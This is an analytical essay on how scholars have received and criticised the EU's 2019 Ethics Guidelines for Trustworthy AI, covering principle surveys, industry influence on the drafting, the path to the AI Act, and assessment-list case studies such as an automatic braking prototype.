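# Academic Reception and Critiques of the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

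## The guidelines and their place in surveys of AI ethics principles

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* are a non-binding European document on how organisations should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), 52 experts appointed by the European Commission in 2018, published them on 8 April 2019. They later informed the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. Scholars' three main criticisms are that the principles are vague and voluntary, that they do not influence engineering practice, and that trust is the wrong goal.

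The members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence came from technology companies, NGOs and academia, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019). Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says they were asked to write ethics guidelines first and policy and investment recommendations second. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December, and a public consultation drew more than 500 comments.

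In the final text, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical component starts from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand a system and hold someone to account for it). The European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the seven requirements the group derived from these principles. People must be able to make informed decisions and oversee a system, and the system must be secure, accurate and safe even when something goes wrong. Its makers must protect privacy and maintain the quality of their data, be transparent about how the system works and what it cannot do, avoid unfair bias and make it accessible to everyone. AI should also benefit society and the environment, and someone should be accountable for its outcomes, with audits and a route to redress.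 An assessment list turns the requirements into questions for developers and deployers. Organisations tested the list in the second half of 2019, and the group presented a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020.

All of this is soft law, meaning guidance without legal force. The experts wrote in the draft that the guidelines "are not legally binding" and are not meant to replace regulation.

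### Eighty-four documents and eleven principles

Companies, ministries and professional bodies had already issued dozens of AI ethics documents when the guidelines appeared. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether these documents were converging on one view of what ethical AI requires. No database of such documents existed, so they collected 84 in four stages. They found 68 candidates through four web pages that listed AI ethics documents, and kept 27 after screening and removing duplicates. Six Google searches, on phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", added 28 more, and following references between documents added 17. They found the last 12 by monitoring the literature until 23 April 2019.

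The final guidelines were only two weeks old when the survey closed, so it could hardly have covered them without that last stage. The survey's reference list dates the guidelines 2019, so Jobin and colleagues apparently used the final text rather than the December 2018 draft.

To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. One researcher attached 3,457 labels, or codes, to passages in the texts, and 1,180 of these labels concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted the labels into 13 categories, then merged two of those into others, leaving 11 principles. Each "principle" is therefore a group of terms that the coders judged to belong together. The transparency group includes explainability, interpretability, disclosure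 and the guidelines' own term, explicability.

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm) and responsibility each appeared in 60, and privacy in 47. The other six principles each appeared in fewer than half.

The list of codes makes it possible to line up the seven requirements with the survey's principles:

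| Requirement in the guidelines | Closest principle in the survey | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | 73 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Non-maleficence | 60 |
| Accountability | Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy | 47 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Beneficence; sustainability | 41; 14 |
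| Human agency and oversight | Freedom and autonomy | 34 |

The guidelines' requirements match the survey's principles well, but not one-to-one. For example, the guidelines put redress under accountability, while the survey's coders put it under justice. Five of the seven requirements correspond to the five most common principles in the field, so the guidelines are in the mainstream. Trust (28 documents), dignity (13) and solidarity (6) are principles in the survey that have no requirement of their own, though trust appears in the guidelines' title.

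Jobin and colleagues also cite the guidelines, as source 33, in their discussion of eight of the 11 principles. Under transparency, they cite the guidelines for the idea that openness fosters trust and for the advice to disclose a system's limitations. Under justice, they cite them on bias, redress and access to data, and under freedom and autonomy, on protection from manipulation. They also cite them under non-maleficence, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity, but not under responsibility, privacy or beneficence.

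The notes are illustrations, so those three are not gaps. Accountability and privacy are requirements in the guidelines, and both words are on the survey's list of codes, so the missing notes cannot mean missing content.

The more important result is how little agreement a shared principle guarantees. Jobin and colleagues found that documents with the same principle on their list still diverge in four ways:

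- **What the principle means.** For some issuers justice is mainly the absence of bias. Others mean a right to challenge a decision, or fair access to data and to AI's benefits.
- **Why it is important.** Most documents present transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Some value it for legal reasons, others because it builds trust, and a few tie it to democracy.
- **What or whom it applies to.** Depending on the document, the responsible party is the developer, the designer, the "institution" or the whole industry.
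- **How to put it into practice.** To achieve transparency, data protection offices and non-profits mostly propose audits, while technical solutions come mostly from the private sector.

Some of the proposals also conflict with each other. Collecting larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data. In the AI HLEG's draft, the experts warned that correcting bias might clash with privacy, asked organisations to document such trade-offs, and admitted that "there is no set way to deal with" tensions between principles. The guidelines are fairly typical in this respect too, since the field as a whole had not resolved the conflict either.

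### Twenty-two documents scored on 22 issues

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) used a smaller sample and focused more on what the documents left out. It argues more broadly that ethics without enforcement rarely changes what companies do, but its scoring table is useful independently of that argument. Hagendorff chose 22 documents that aimed to cover AI ethics comprehensively, excluding anything more than five years old, most papers with a purely national focus and most company policies. The sample included the European guidelines alongside an American and a Chinese document, as the texts of the three largest AI "superpowers".

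The table has 22 rows, one for each issue, and a document earns a mark if its authors explicitly discuss the issue in at least one paragraph. Privacy and fairness are the most common issues, with 18 documents each, followed by accountability with 17. The guidelines get 9 marks, slightly below the average of 10 and behind the OECD's principles (12) and the Beijing AI Principles (13).

Hagendorff's article scores the December 2018 draft of the guidelines, although the final version, the one most people mean, had come out almost ten months earlier. The article's table attributes the document to "Pekka et al. 2018", and its reference list describes it as a working document for stakeholders' consultation, the wording on the draft's cover.

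The draft and final versions differ enough that the score of 9 needs rechecking before it is quoted for the April 2019 text. The draft had two components, five principles and ten requirements. The final version dropped the fifth principle, beneficence (the duty to do good). It merged eight of the draft requirements into four, combining robustness with safety, for instance, and privacy with data governance. It kept transparency and accountability, and added a seventh requirement, societal and environmental well-being, which had no counterpart in the draft's ten.

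Hagendorff's list of omissions across the field has held up better than the individual scores, at least in outline. Almost no document dealt with the hidden harms of AI, including lithium mining, electronic waste, energy use, and the low pay of "clickworkers" who label data and moderate content. Hardly any discussed political abuse through automated propaganda, deepfakes, micro-targeting or election fraud. None discussed how far industry money shapes university research on AI. Jobin and colleagues, who reviewed nearly four times as many documents, similarly found sustainability in only 14 of 84 and called its neglect problematic because AI computing uses so much energy.

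The draft that Hagendorff scored does slightly better than this summary suggests. One of its footnotes covers the computing power and data warehouses that AI systems need, and the minerals for batteries, which often come from uncertified mines where people work in inhumane conditions. A footnote is too little to earn a mark under the paragraph rule, so the score may be fair. But the footnote is hard to reconcile with the statement that only one document, the *AI Now 2019 Report*, acknowledged that producing AI might itself undermine sustainability. The experts' lists of principles, requirements and critical concerns contain nothing that answers the complaint about industry funding of research.

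A clearer error concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Hagendorff wrote that the guidelines in the sample did not discuss AGI, and that all of them omitted machine consciousness. But the AI HLEG's draft has a subsection in which the experts named artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI as possible long-term concerns. They added footnotes on the suffering that conscious machines might undergo and on the risk that a self-improving system could lose its alignment with human values.

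Hagendorff thought this omission justified because such technologies were "purely speculative", and cited the view that "real" experts regarded strong AI as rather absurd. That judgement, made in early 2020, has held up poorly. *It's Soon* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The forecasts may be wrong, but serious people now disagree mainly about when such systems will arrive. The AI HLEG also used the word "speculative" in 2018, but concluded more sensibly that the topic deserved attention and research money, because the harm might be very high even if the probability was very low.

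### What a count leaves out

The subsection on long-term concerns opens with a note that it had "proven to be highly controversial" among the AI HLEG's members and that they had not agreed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had commented on the draft in January, published a blog post about the result the day after the final text came out. He had worked on passages for the guidelines with Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, but none of that work appeared in the final version.

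Metzinger judged the legal grounding in European fundamental rights excellent and the abstract principles "at least acceptable", but thought the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed. Häggström's post endorses this verdict but does not describe the rejected passages.

This testimony comes from someone whose side lost an argument over drafting, so it deserves somewhat less weight, but the draft partly supports it. The members confirm in their own note that the long-term material was in dispute. The draft also contained a promise to develop tailored assessment lists for selected use cases in the final version, which is close to what Häggström and Metzinger say went missing.

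Surveys of principles are poorly suited to capturing a complaint of this kind, because they give a strict rule the same mark as a paragraph of general concern. In Hagendorff's figures, Microsoft's AI principles run to 75 words and score 6, while the guidelines run to 16,546 words and score 9. That is about 12 words per mark for Microsoft and more than 1,800 for the AI HLEG. The scoring rule accepts brief mentions only in very short documents made up entirely of them, so the same sentence could earn a mark in Microsoft's list but not in the guidelines.

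Hagendorff's averages need similar care. Industry documents cover 9.1 issues on average and scientific ones 10.8, but two long volumes from the IEEE, an engineers' association, raise the industry average. They cover 14 and 18 issues, while the other six industry documents average 6.8.

The choice of categories also affects the rankings. Privacy is joint first in Hagendorff's table, with 82% of documents, but fifth in the survey by Jobin and colleagues, with 56%. Transparency leads their ranking partly because they count explainability as a form of it, whereas Hagendorff gives explainability its own row. Neither choice is wrong, but they make a document's position in the ranking depend on decisions unrelated to the document.

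Another problem is that some of the documents are not independent of each other. The AI HLEG's draft took its five principles from AI4People, which had condensed the principles of six earlier documents, among them the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montréal Declaration and a House of Lords report. Four of the five came originally from a medical ethics textbook. The collection of 84 includes AI4People, the AI HLEG and the issuers of all six earlier documents, so part of the agreement among their documents comes from borrowing. The experts were open about this and said they saw benefits in convergence, which is a reasonable view for people drafting a policy document. But it complicates counting how many documents support a principle, because the same idea is counted again each time one document takes it from another.

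The counts support only the claim that the guidelines cover the same topics as most documents of their time and give the environment more prominence than most did. One has to read the documents to tell whether the guidelines recommend the same things as others with the same headings, and the four divergences suggest that they often do not.

A later survey, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023), reviewed 200 documents and sorted their content into 17 principles. Transparency again came first, followed by safety, justice, privacy and accountability, so the core principles that Jobin and colleagues found were not an accident of their smaller sample. The two surveys differ in how they classify trustworthiness, the central term of the European guidelines. Jobin and colleagues counted it under trust, which they kept as a separate principle, while *Worldwide AI Ethics* grouped it with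 reliability, safety and security.

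## The charge that the principles are vague and voluntary

Critics often combine the objection that the guidelines do not settle what a developer should do with the objection that nobody has to follow them. Fixing one problem would not fix the other, because a rule's precision does not depend on whether it is binding. Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, made both objections in a single sentence, complaining that ethical guidelines are "mostly too vague and elastic" and have no effect until industry adopts them.

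### Guidance for when principles conflict

Molavi Vasse'i, a technology lawyer, doubted that Europe needed another list of principles, since the new ones largely repeated those of earlier documents. Even the Beijing AI Principles, written in what the article calls a dystopian surveillance state, had much the same headings. If experts in Brussels and Beijing can both endorse fairness and transparency, endorsing those words alone cannot commit anyone to very much.

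Smuha, who coordinated the AI HLEG's work, drew the opposite conclusion from the same documents. She argued that companies in a single European market needed to know which rules to use, and that the group's main task was to turn abstract principles into practical steps. That is a fair reason for writing a new document, but it answers the vagueness objection only if the steps help in hard cases.

The principles are hardest to apply when two of them conflict. Molavi Vasse'i argued that codes of ethics fail to acknowledge such conflicts and that the guidelines offer no way to resolve them, so the more powerful side wins, usually at citizens' expense. Molavi Vasse'i proposed using human rights law instead, because it is already binding and has an established method for weighing one right against another. The argument follows *An End to Ethics Washing*, a then-forthcoming chapter by Karen Yeung,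 Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna.

Part of this criticism is wrong about the final text. Smuha reports that the group added a section on trade-offs after the public consultation because commenters had asked for one. Under that section, practitioners should identify the interests at stake, state the conflict openly, assess the risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document their decision. Someone must be accountable for the decision and keep it under review. Some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be balanced against other interests, and where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form".

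The experts also drew their four principles from human rights, at least on paper, citing the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law, though Molavi Vasse'i's article quotes only a footnote on the subject. The narrower disagreement is over how to use those rights. The experts used them as a source of principles, whereas Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna wanted to use them as a method for deciding cases. The experts conceded much of this point when they wrote that practitioners could not be expected to find the right solution from the principles alone.

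### Checking a hiring model for ethnic bias

A company might use a model to screen 1,000 job applicants, 800 from the ethnic majority and 200 from a minority. If the model shortlists 180 majority applicants and 20 minority applicants, the success rates are 22.5% and 10%, but a company that does not know anyone's ethnicity sees only that 20% of applicants got through. Deleting ethnicity from the model's inputs does not help much, because names, postcodes and schools can stand in for it. To measure the bias, the company needs the ethnicity data that privacy requirements would exclude.

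Under the guidelines, the company would notice that non-discrimination and privacy are both requirements, write down the conflict, consider the risks and record a decision. Two companies could follow the guidelines conscientiously and still reach opposite decisions about whether to collect the data.

European courts handle such clashes with a proportionality test. They ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure would achieve it, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. Detecting discrimination is clearly a legitimate aim. Ethnic data would help do that here, though not at a firm with a dozen applicants, where differences in the figures would mostly be due to chance.

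The main question in this case is how much data collection is necessary. The company can compare two success rates without recording ethnicity in every personnel file. It could ask applicants to volunteer the information on a separate form, let only the people doing the check see it, and delete it afterwards. That limited intrusion seems worth accepting when nobody would otherwise find out that minority applicants have less than half the other applicants' chance of success.

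The human-rights approach resolves more of the question than the guidelines do, because it gives a reason to collect the data and a reason to limit that collection. Two judges could still disagree about the final balance, and human rights law mainly binds states, so it usually affects a private employer only through legislation. Its larger advantage is that a court or a parliament can settle the question for everyone.

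The guidelines gave the company a decent procedure but no answer to this question. EU legislators settled much of it five years later in the AI Act. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

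### What voluntary ethics can achieve

The objection about enforcement applies even to clear guidance, since a company can ignore it as easily as vague guidance. Hagendorff argued that there is no real means of enforcing ethical demands. Breaking a code might damage a company's reputation somewhat, or lead to someone losing membership of a professional body, but neither is much of a threat. Commercial incentives are much stronger. Companies are in a hurry to make money from machine learning, engineers have little power to raise concerns, and skipping the ethical questions is the easiest course.

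There are exceptions, such as Google's withdrawal from Maven, an American military AI project, after its employees protested. Hagendorff accepts that such protests can have genuine ethical motives but adds that companies also fear for their reputation, which has economic value. This makes the argument a little hard to refute, though the general point about weak sanctions is sound. Molavi Vasse'i cites a supporting count by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which found that 21 of 83 guidelines were voluntary commitments, quality seals or something similar, and that only three of those 21 mentioned any oversight or quality control.

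Hagendorff makes the bolder claim that voluntary commitments discourage legislation. When companies and research institutes write their own codes, they suggest to legislators that internal governance is enough and specific laws are unnecessary. This political form of "ethics washing" was a common worry in 2019.

However, the claim does not automatically apply to the European guidelines. Hagendorff was writing about codes that industry and science drew up for themselves, and the scoring table lists the European document as a government one. The claim would apply if industry had shaped the guidelines to suit itself or if the Commission had used them in place of law, and critics have suggested both.

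### Company seats and missing red lines

Molavi Vasse'i counted 23 company representatives among the 52 experts, from firms such as Nokia, Google, IBM and Airbus. The trade association DigitalEurope had another seat, and its members include Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and the software company SAP. SAP had two more links to the group, one of them through the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Fewer than ten experts represented consumers or human rights, and the group had no academic specialist in data protection.

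The article concludes that half the group represented industry. This is a slight exaggeration, since it lists 24 of the 52 seats, or 46%, as industry seats, but industry clearly had more seats than civil society.

Numbers do not prove influence, and the main evidence of influence concerns "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group had asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, to draw these up. After several workshops, they listed autonomous weapons, Chinese-style citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Molavi Vasse'i, industry members then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and the topics appear as "critical concerns".

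The account of the lobbying rests on a newspaper article by Metzinger, the best-known insider criticism of the guidelines as "ethics washing". He was on the losing side of this dispute too, but the published text supports his account of the outcome. The draft that the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released in December 2018 already used the phrase "critical concerns", so at least some of the softening happened before the public saw a draft.

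Smuha replies that no faction could impose its views, because the group had to adopt the text by consensus. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. She also says that divisions over the most controversial subjects, such as artificial general intelligence, often did not follow stakeholder groups.

This is good evidence against a simple industry takeover, but weaker evidence that industry didn't block the red lines. Consensus makes it easier to keep a sentence out of a document than to put one in, so a determined minority can block a prohibition, and company representatives were a large minority. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but the group was proud of its unity and had reasons not to call one. The general rule about unacceptable trade-offs survived, perhaps because it didn't name any product on the market.

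### "Trustworthy AI" as an empty signifier

In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) look for industry's influence in the wording of the guidelines. They use the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a term whose meaning stays open enough for groups that disagree to unite behind it. One of their examples is "sustainability", which supporters of green growth take to mean investment in energy-saving technology and degrowth activists take to mean using less energy. Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that "trustworthy AI" united lawyers, ethicists and the AI industry in the same way.

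The vagueness that critics usually complain about was useful if the guidelines were meant to hold a coalition together until someone could legislate, since a sharper definition might have driven some members away. But Laclau also held that one member of any such coalition ends up presenting its own interpretation as everyone's, and Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that industry did this here.

Stamboliev and Christiaens first cite passages that seem to put ethics after innovation. The experts wrote that Europe must understand how "to best support AI development, deployment and use", and they hoped that trustworthiness would give European producers a competitive advantage. Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude that AI innovation is the real goal and that ethics is a "fire extinguisher" for use when something goes wrong.

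The first quotation does not support so strong a conclusion. In the full sentence, the purpose of the support is for everyone to thrive and for Europe to build a better future while remaining competitive. The rule on unacceptable trade-offs also applies to development, before any problem has arisen. The passages about competitive advantage are better evidence because they show that the experts wanted to persuade businesses to accept the framework, though the experts could still have been sincere about it.

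Their second argument is stronger. In the section on tensions, the experts discussed conflicts between ethical principles but not conflicts between ethics and profit. Stamboliev and Christiaens point out that when Amazon's experimental recruitment tool turned out to be biased against women, fairness conflicted with cheap screening of CVs. A company could follow the section exactly and document how it balanced privacy and fairness without mentioning the cost savings that made it want the system.

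These critics go too far in adding that the experts excluded the question of whether to pursue an AI project at all, because the guidelines' section on trade-offs tells developers to stop in some cases. The passage they cite on work, which says governments need to retrain half of all employees, comes from the expert group's separate policy recommendations.

The third set of passages concerns who does the assessing. The assessment list addresses a "you" who owns data sets and allocates tasks between people and machines, so the reader is evidently a manager. The advice on involving stakeholders mostly names departments inside the company and treats outsiders as optional. Stamboliev and Christiaens are right that this leaves companies judging themselves. The later version kept the format, and the European Commission describes it as a self-assessment checklist. But a checklist for developers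 has to address developers, and the bigger fault is that nobody outside the company checks their answers.

The whole reading mistakenly treats the three components of trustworthy AI as three interest groups, with lawyers behind "lawful", ethicists behind "ethical" and industry behind "robust". The experts defined robustness as a property of systems that keeps them from causing harm by accident, which consumers want at least as much as manufacturers do. Stamboliev and Christiaens themselves call their reading partial and say that ethics keeps some authority in the text. Their reading shows that the experts avoided a direct confrontation with commercial interests, but not that industry's demands controlled the result.

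### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The Commission may have used the guidelines as a substitute for law. Molavi Vasse'i saw signs of this at the first European AI Assembly in June 2019, where a panel on regulation was titled "50 shades of self-regulation". Most panellists criticised self-regulation, but the moderator, an AI HLEG member who held a Google-sponsored chair, left their objections out of the closing summary. Molavi Vasse'i also warned that restating legal duties in a non-binding document might lead companies to take them less seriously.

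Smuha answers that the group's mandate was to write non-binding guidelines and that expert groups cannot make law, so the critics were addressing the wrong people. When commenters complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics, the group set up a small legal task force to review the text. It separated "lawful" from "ethical" in the definition of trustworthy AI, and the final version restates that the guidelines are not meant to replace or deter regulation.

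Smuha's better evidence is that the same experts published policy recommendations in June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, calling for the EU to explore binding rules on the critical concerns. They also asked it to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The wording is cautious, but a group determined to avoid regulation would probably not have proposed these measures. Writing in 2019, before the outcome was known, Smuha presented the guidelines as one step towards a wider governance framework.

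The Commission followed the guidelines with a White Paper on AI in February 2020, which noted that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover their requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems concerning data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, all of which have clear predecessors among the guidelines' seven requirements. The pilot assessment list had included a question on whether the organisation had carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act made a legal duty for public bodies and some private deployers.

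The guidelines remain voluntary under the EU AI Act. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements as non-binding and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct. Article 95 encourages such codes, including for systems that are not high-risk, and names the guidelines as one source for them. The Act also leaves environmental sustainability largely to these codes.

The AI Act covers more of Metzinger's red lines than the guidelines' drafting history suggested it would. It bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live face recognition in public places. It also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Autonomous weapons are the only item on his list that it doesn't cover, because it excludes military AI.

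These duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the obligations for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, since August 2025. Most high-risk duties, including those on recruitment tools, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as recruitment, to December 2027 at the latest. If the duties were delayed until then, the company in the hiring example would face its first high-risk duties under the Act more than eight years after the guidelines appeared.

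This history counts against the idea that the guidelines kept binding law away. The voluntary track does not seem to have delayed even the first legislative step, since the White Paper came out before the revised assessment list was ready. But nobody can say whether the Act would have been stricter or faster without the guidelines, and the fact that they came first does not prove that they led to it. The sequence is also little evidence about companies' own codes, which were what Hagendorff was criticizing.

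The legislators evidently agreed with Hagendorff about enforcement. They set fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for violating the Act's bans, but no penalty for ignoring the guidelines.

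## The gap between the principles and engineering practice

A company could accept every principle in the guidelines and still build the system it had already planned. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why by comparing AI development with medicine. The guidelines' principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, which have influenced doctors' training and hospital policy for decades. Mittelstadt argues that these principles work in medicine because of the institutions around them, and that AI development has few equivalent institutions.

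### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of keeping the patient healthy. The law reinforces this by giving doctors a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that patients need this duty because they usually can't tell whether a treatment suits them, so a doctor without it could put them through unnecessary surgery. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Companies owe their main duty to shareholders, and the people a system affects are often not its customers. Hospitals also have budgets to balance, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' health for profit.

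Medicine also has a long professional history and has often learned from disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Software engineers' codes of ethics are short and general by comparison. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn whom their systems have harmed.

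The third difference is in method. Doctors rarely reason directly from a principle such as beneficence, because ethics committees, precedents and hospital policies already establish what it requires in most cases. Methods exist for building values into technology, but researchers have tried them mainly in universities, where commercial pressure is lower. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not justify any particular rule derived from it, so each step from principle to rule needs its own argument.

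Finally, a negligent doctor can lose their licence and be sued for malpractice. Most countries do not require software engineers to hold a licence, so an engineer expelled from a professional body can keep working.

Mittelstadt wrote that if AI ethics led to a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties, the principles-based approach could be considered a success. The AI Act meets that test only in part. It provides some accountability through fines, and some method for putting principles into practice by requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. But it creates no duty of loyalty to the people a system affects, and it regulates products and companies without licensing individual developers.

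Even accountability is weaker than in medicine. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter on the law, objects that legislators left crucial regulatory tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight or effective redress. For instance, the maker of a recruitment tool generally checks its own compliance before putting the tool on the market.

### Testing a code of ethics on developers

Hagendorff's claim that guidelines barely affect developers' decisions relies on one experiment. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals who had at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer, then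 judged 11 scenarios, many adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online.

About half the participants read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat a pollution test. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

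This is discouraging, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. By a rough calculation, with only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would miss a real difference of 20 percentage points on a given scenario about half the time. The comparison group had also just read about ethical standards, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and gave them only two actions to choose from. They cite six earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

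We can learn even less about the guidelines from the experiment, because none of its participants read them or used their assessment list. Answering the list's dozens of questions about a team's own system is very different from reading a short code before filling in a questionnaire. Mittelstadt cites a broader meta-analysis of unethical behaviour at work, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect, but that codes did have an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

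In the experiment, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind. But it fits Mittelstadt's account of medicine as a profession that learned from its scandals. McNamara and colleagues suggest using such stories to help developers see the consequences of their choices.

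### From explicability to a log file

One team's published answers make it possible to trace the transparency requirement to a design decision. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the revised list, ALTAI, to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes automatically for pedestrians. When SMIRK's radar detects a likely collision less than four seconds away, a neural network checks a camera image, and the car brakes if the network finds a pedestrian.

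1. The principle is explicability, and the team must decide who needs to understand the system. Borg and colleagues name drivers, the car maker, courts, insurers and government agencies, who need quite different explanations.
2. The requirement is transparency, which ALTAI divides into traceability, explainability and communication. The team set communication aside because SMIRK's supplier would not deal directly with drivers.
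3. One traceability question is whether the team can trace which data the system used for a particular decision. "Data" could mean the camera image from that moment or the many images from which the network learned.
4. The engineering decision was to log every braking decision with its camera image and radar reading, and to keep a record of each version of the training data. The logs must also distinguish a mistake by the network from a case in which SMIRK's "safety cage", a filter for unfamiliar images, rejected the picture.

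Taking the question seriously would therefore lead a team to build in logs that it might otherwise omit. The list doesn't specify how long to keep the logs or who may see them, though, and both matter because street images contain faces. Borg and colleagues propose blurring the faces automatically and restricting access to the data. They are too optimistic in saying that the logs would reveal which training data were decisive. Good records show which images trained the network, but tracing one prediction to particular images is much harder.

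The same requirement leads to different features in a hospital. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) lists data and model logs as suitable evidence, but also an explanation for each case and a "model card", a short document about the system for its users. Unlike a driver whose car is about to brake, a doctor has time to read an explanation before acting on a diagnosis.

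### The case against checklists

Critics of the checklist doubted that its questions would make developers think at all. *From Shortcut to Sleight of Hand* (2019) discusses the pilot version and came out of a workgroup at a summer institute on AI and society in Edmonton, Canada. The institute's organisers summarise the paper's argument in Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte's *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (2019).

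The workgroup compared the list with pilots' checklists, which work because people already understand how an aircraft operates, what can go wrong and which values are at stake. A pilot knows what each item means and why it is there. The group argued that none of this is true of ethical AI, where many items are ambiguous and the right answer depends on the context, so a completed list could give false confidence.

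The group also worried about companies' motives. A firm might have its lawyers complete the list with answers they could defend later, and regulators or judges might then accept the completed form as proof of good conduct. The group thought the list would almost never lead a company to abandon an attractive project, which an effective ethical filter must sometimes do. But it valued the experts' broader guiding questions, because they could start a discussion without suggesting that it was over.

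The workgroup had about a day and a half, plus a few weeks to polish its work. The organisers describe all the institute's outputs as provisional. A second workgroup at the same event went further than the European experts by turning a set of principles into numerical scores. It warned about false precision but defended scoring as a concrete way to start discussing a specific project.

The AI HLEG's defenders can say much the same of its assessment list. The experts opened it to testing from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and the European Commission collected feedback through a survey, interviews with selected organisations and an online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*. The revised list became a web tool that charts a system's scores on the seven requirements and recommends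 improvements. Insight Centre, the Irish research centre that built the tool, says in its instructions, *How to complete ALTAI*, that the results are "solely meant to help you identify the areas of improvement" and do not guarantee compliance.

That is a good answer to the charge that the experts are offering a certificate, but it is less reassuring about how companies will use the results. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) broadly favour ALTAI in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, and suggest that a company with a high score could respond to a failure by saying "we did everything reasonably expected of us". They present this as a benefit, but it is close to the defensive use that the Edmonton group feared.

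### ALTAI on real projects

The SMIRK assessment is the most detailed test of whether ALTAI's questions are useful to engineers. Two of the eight authors drafted answers from the project's documents, two more revised them with ethics explicitly in mind, and the other four checked them from an industrial perspective. SMIRK is real, but the team invented a supplier, "Company X", and described what that company would do, so the answers can't show that ALTAI changed a product.

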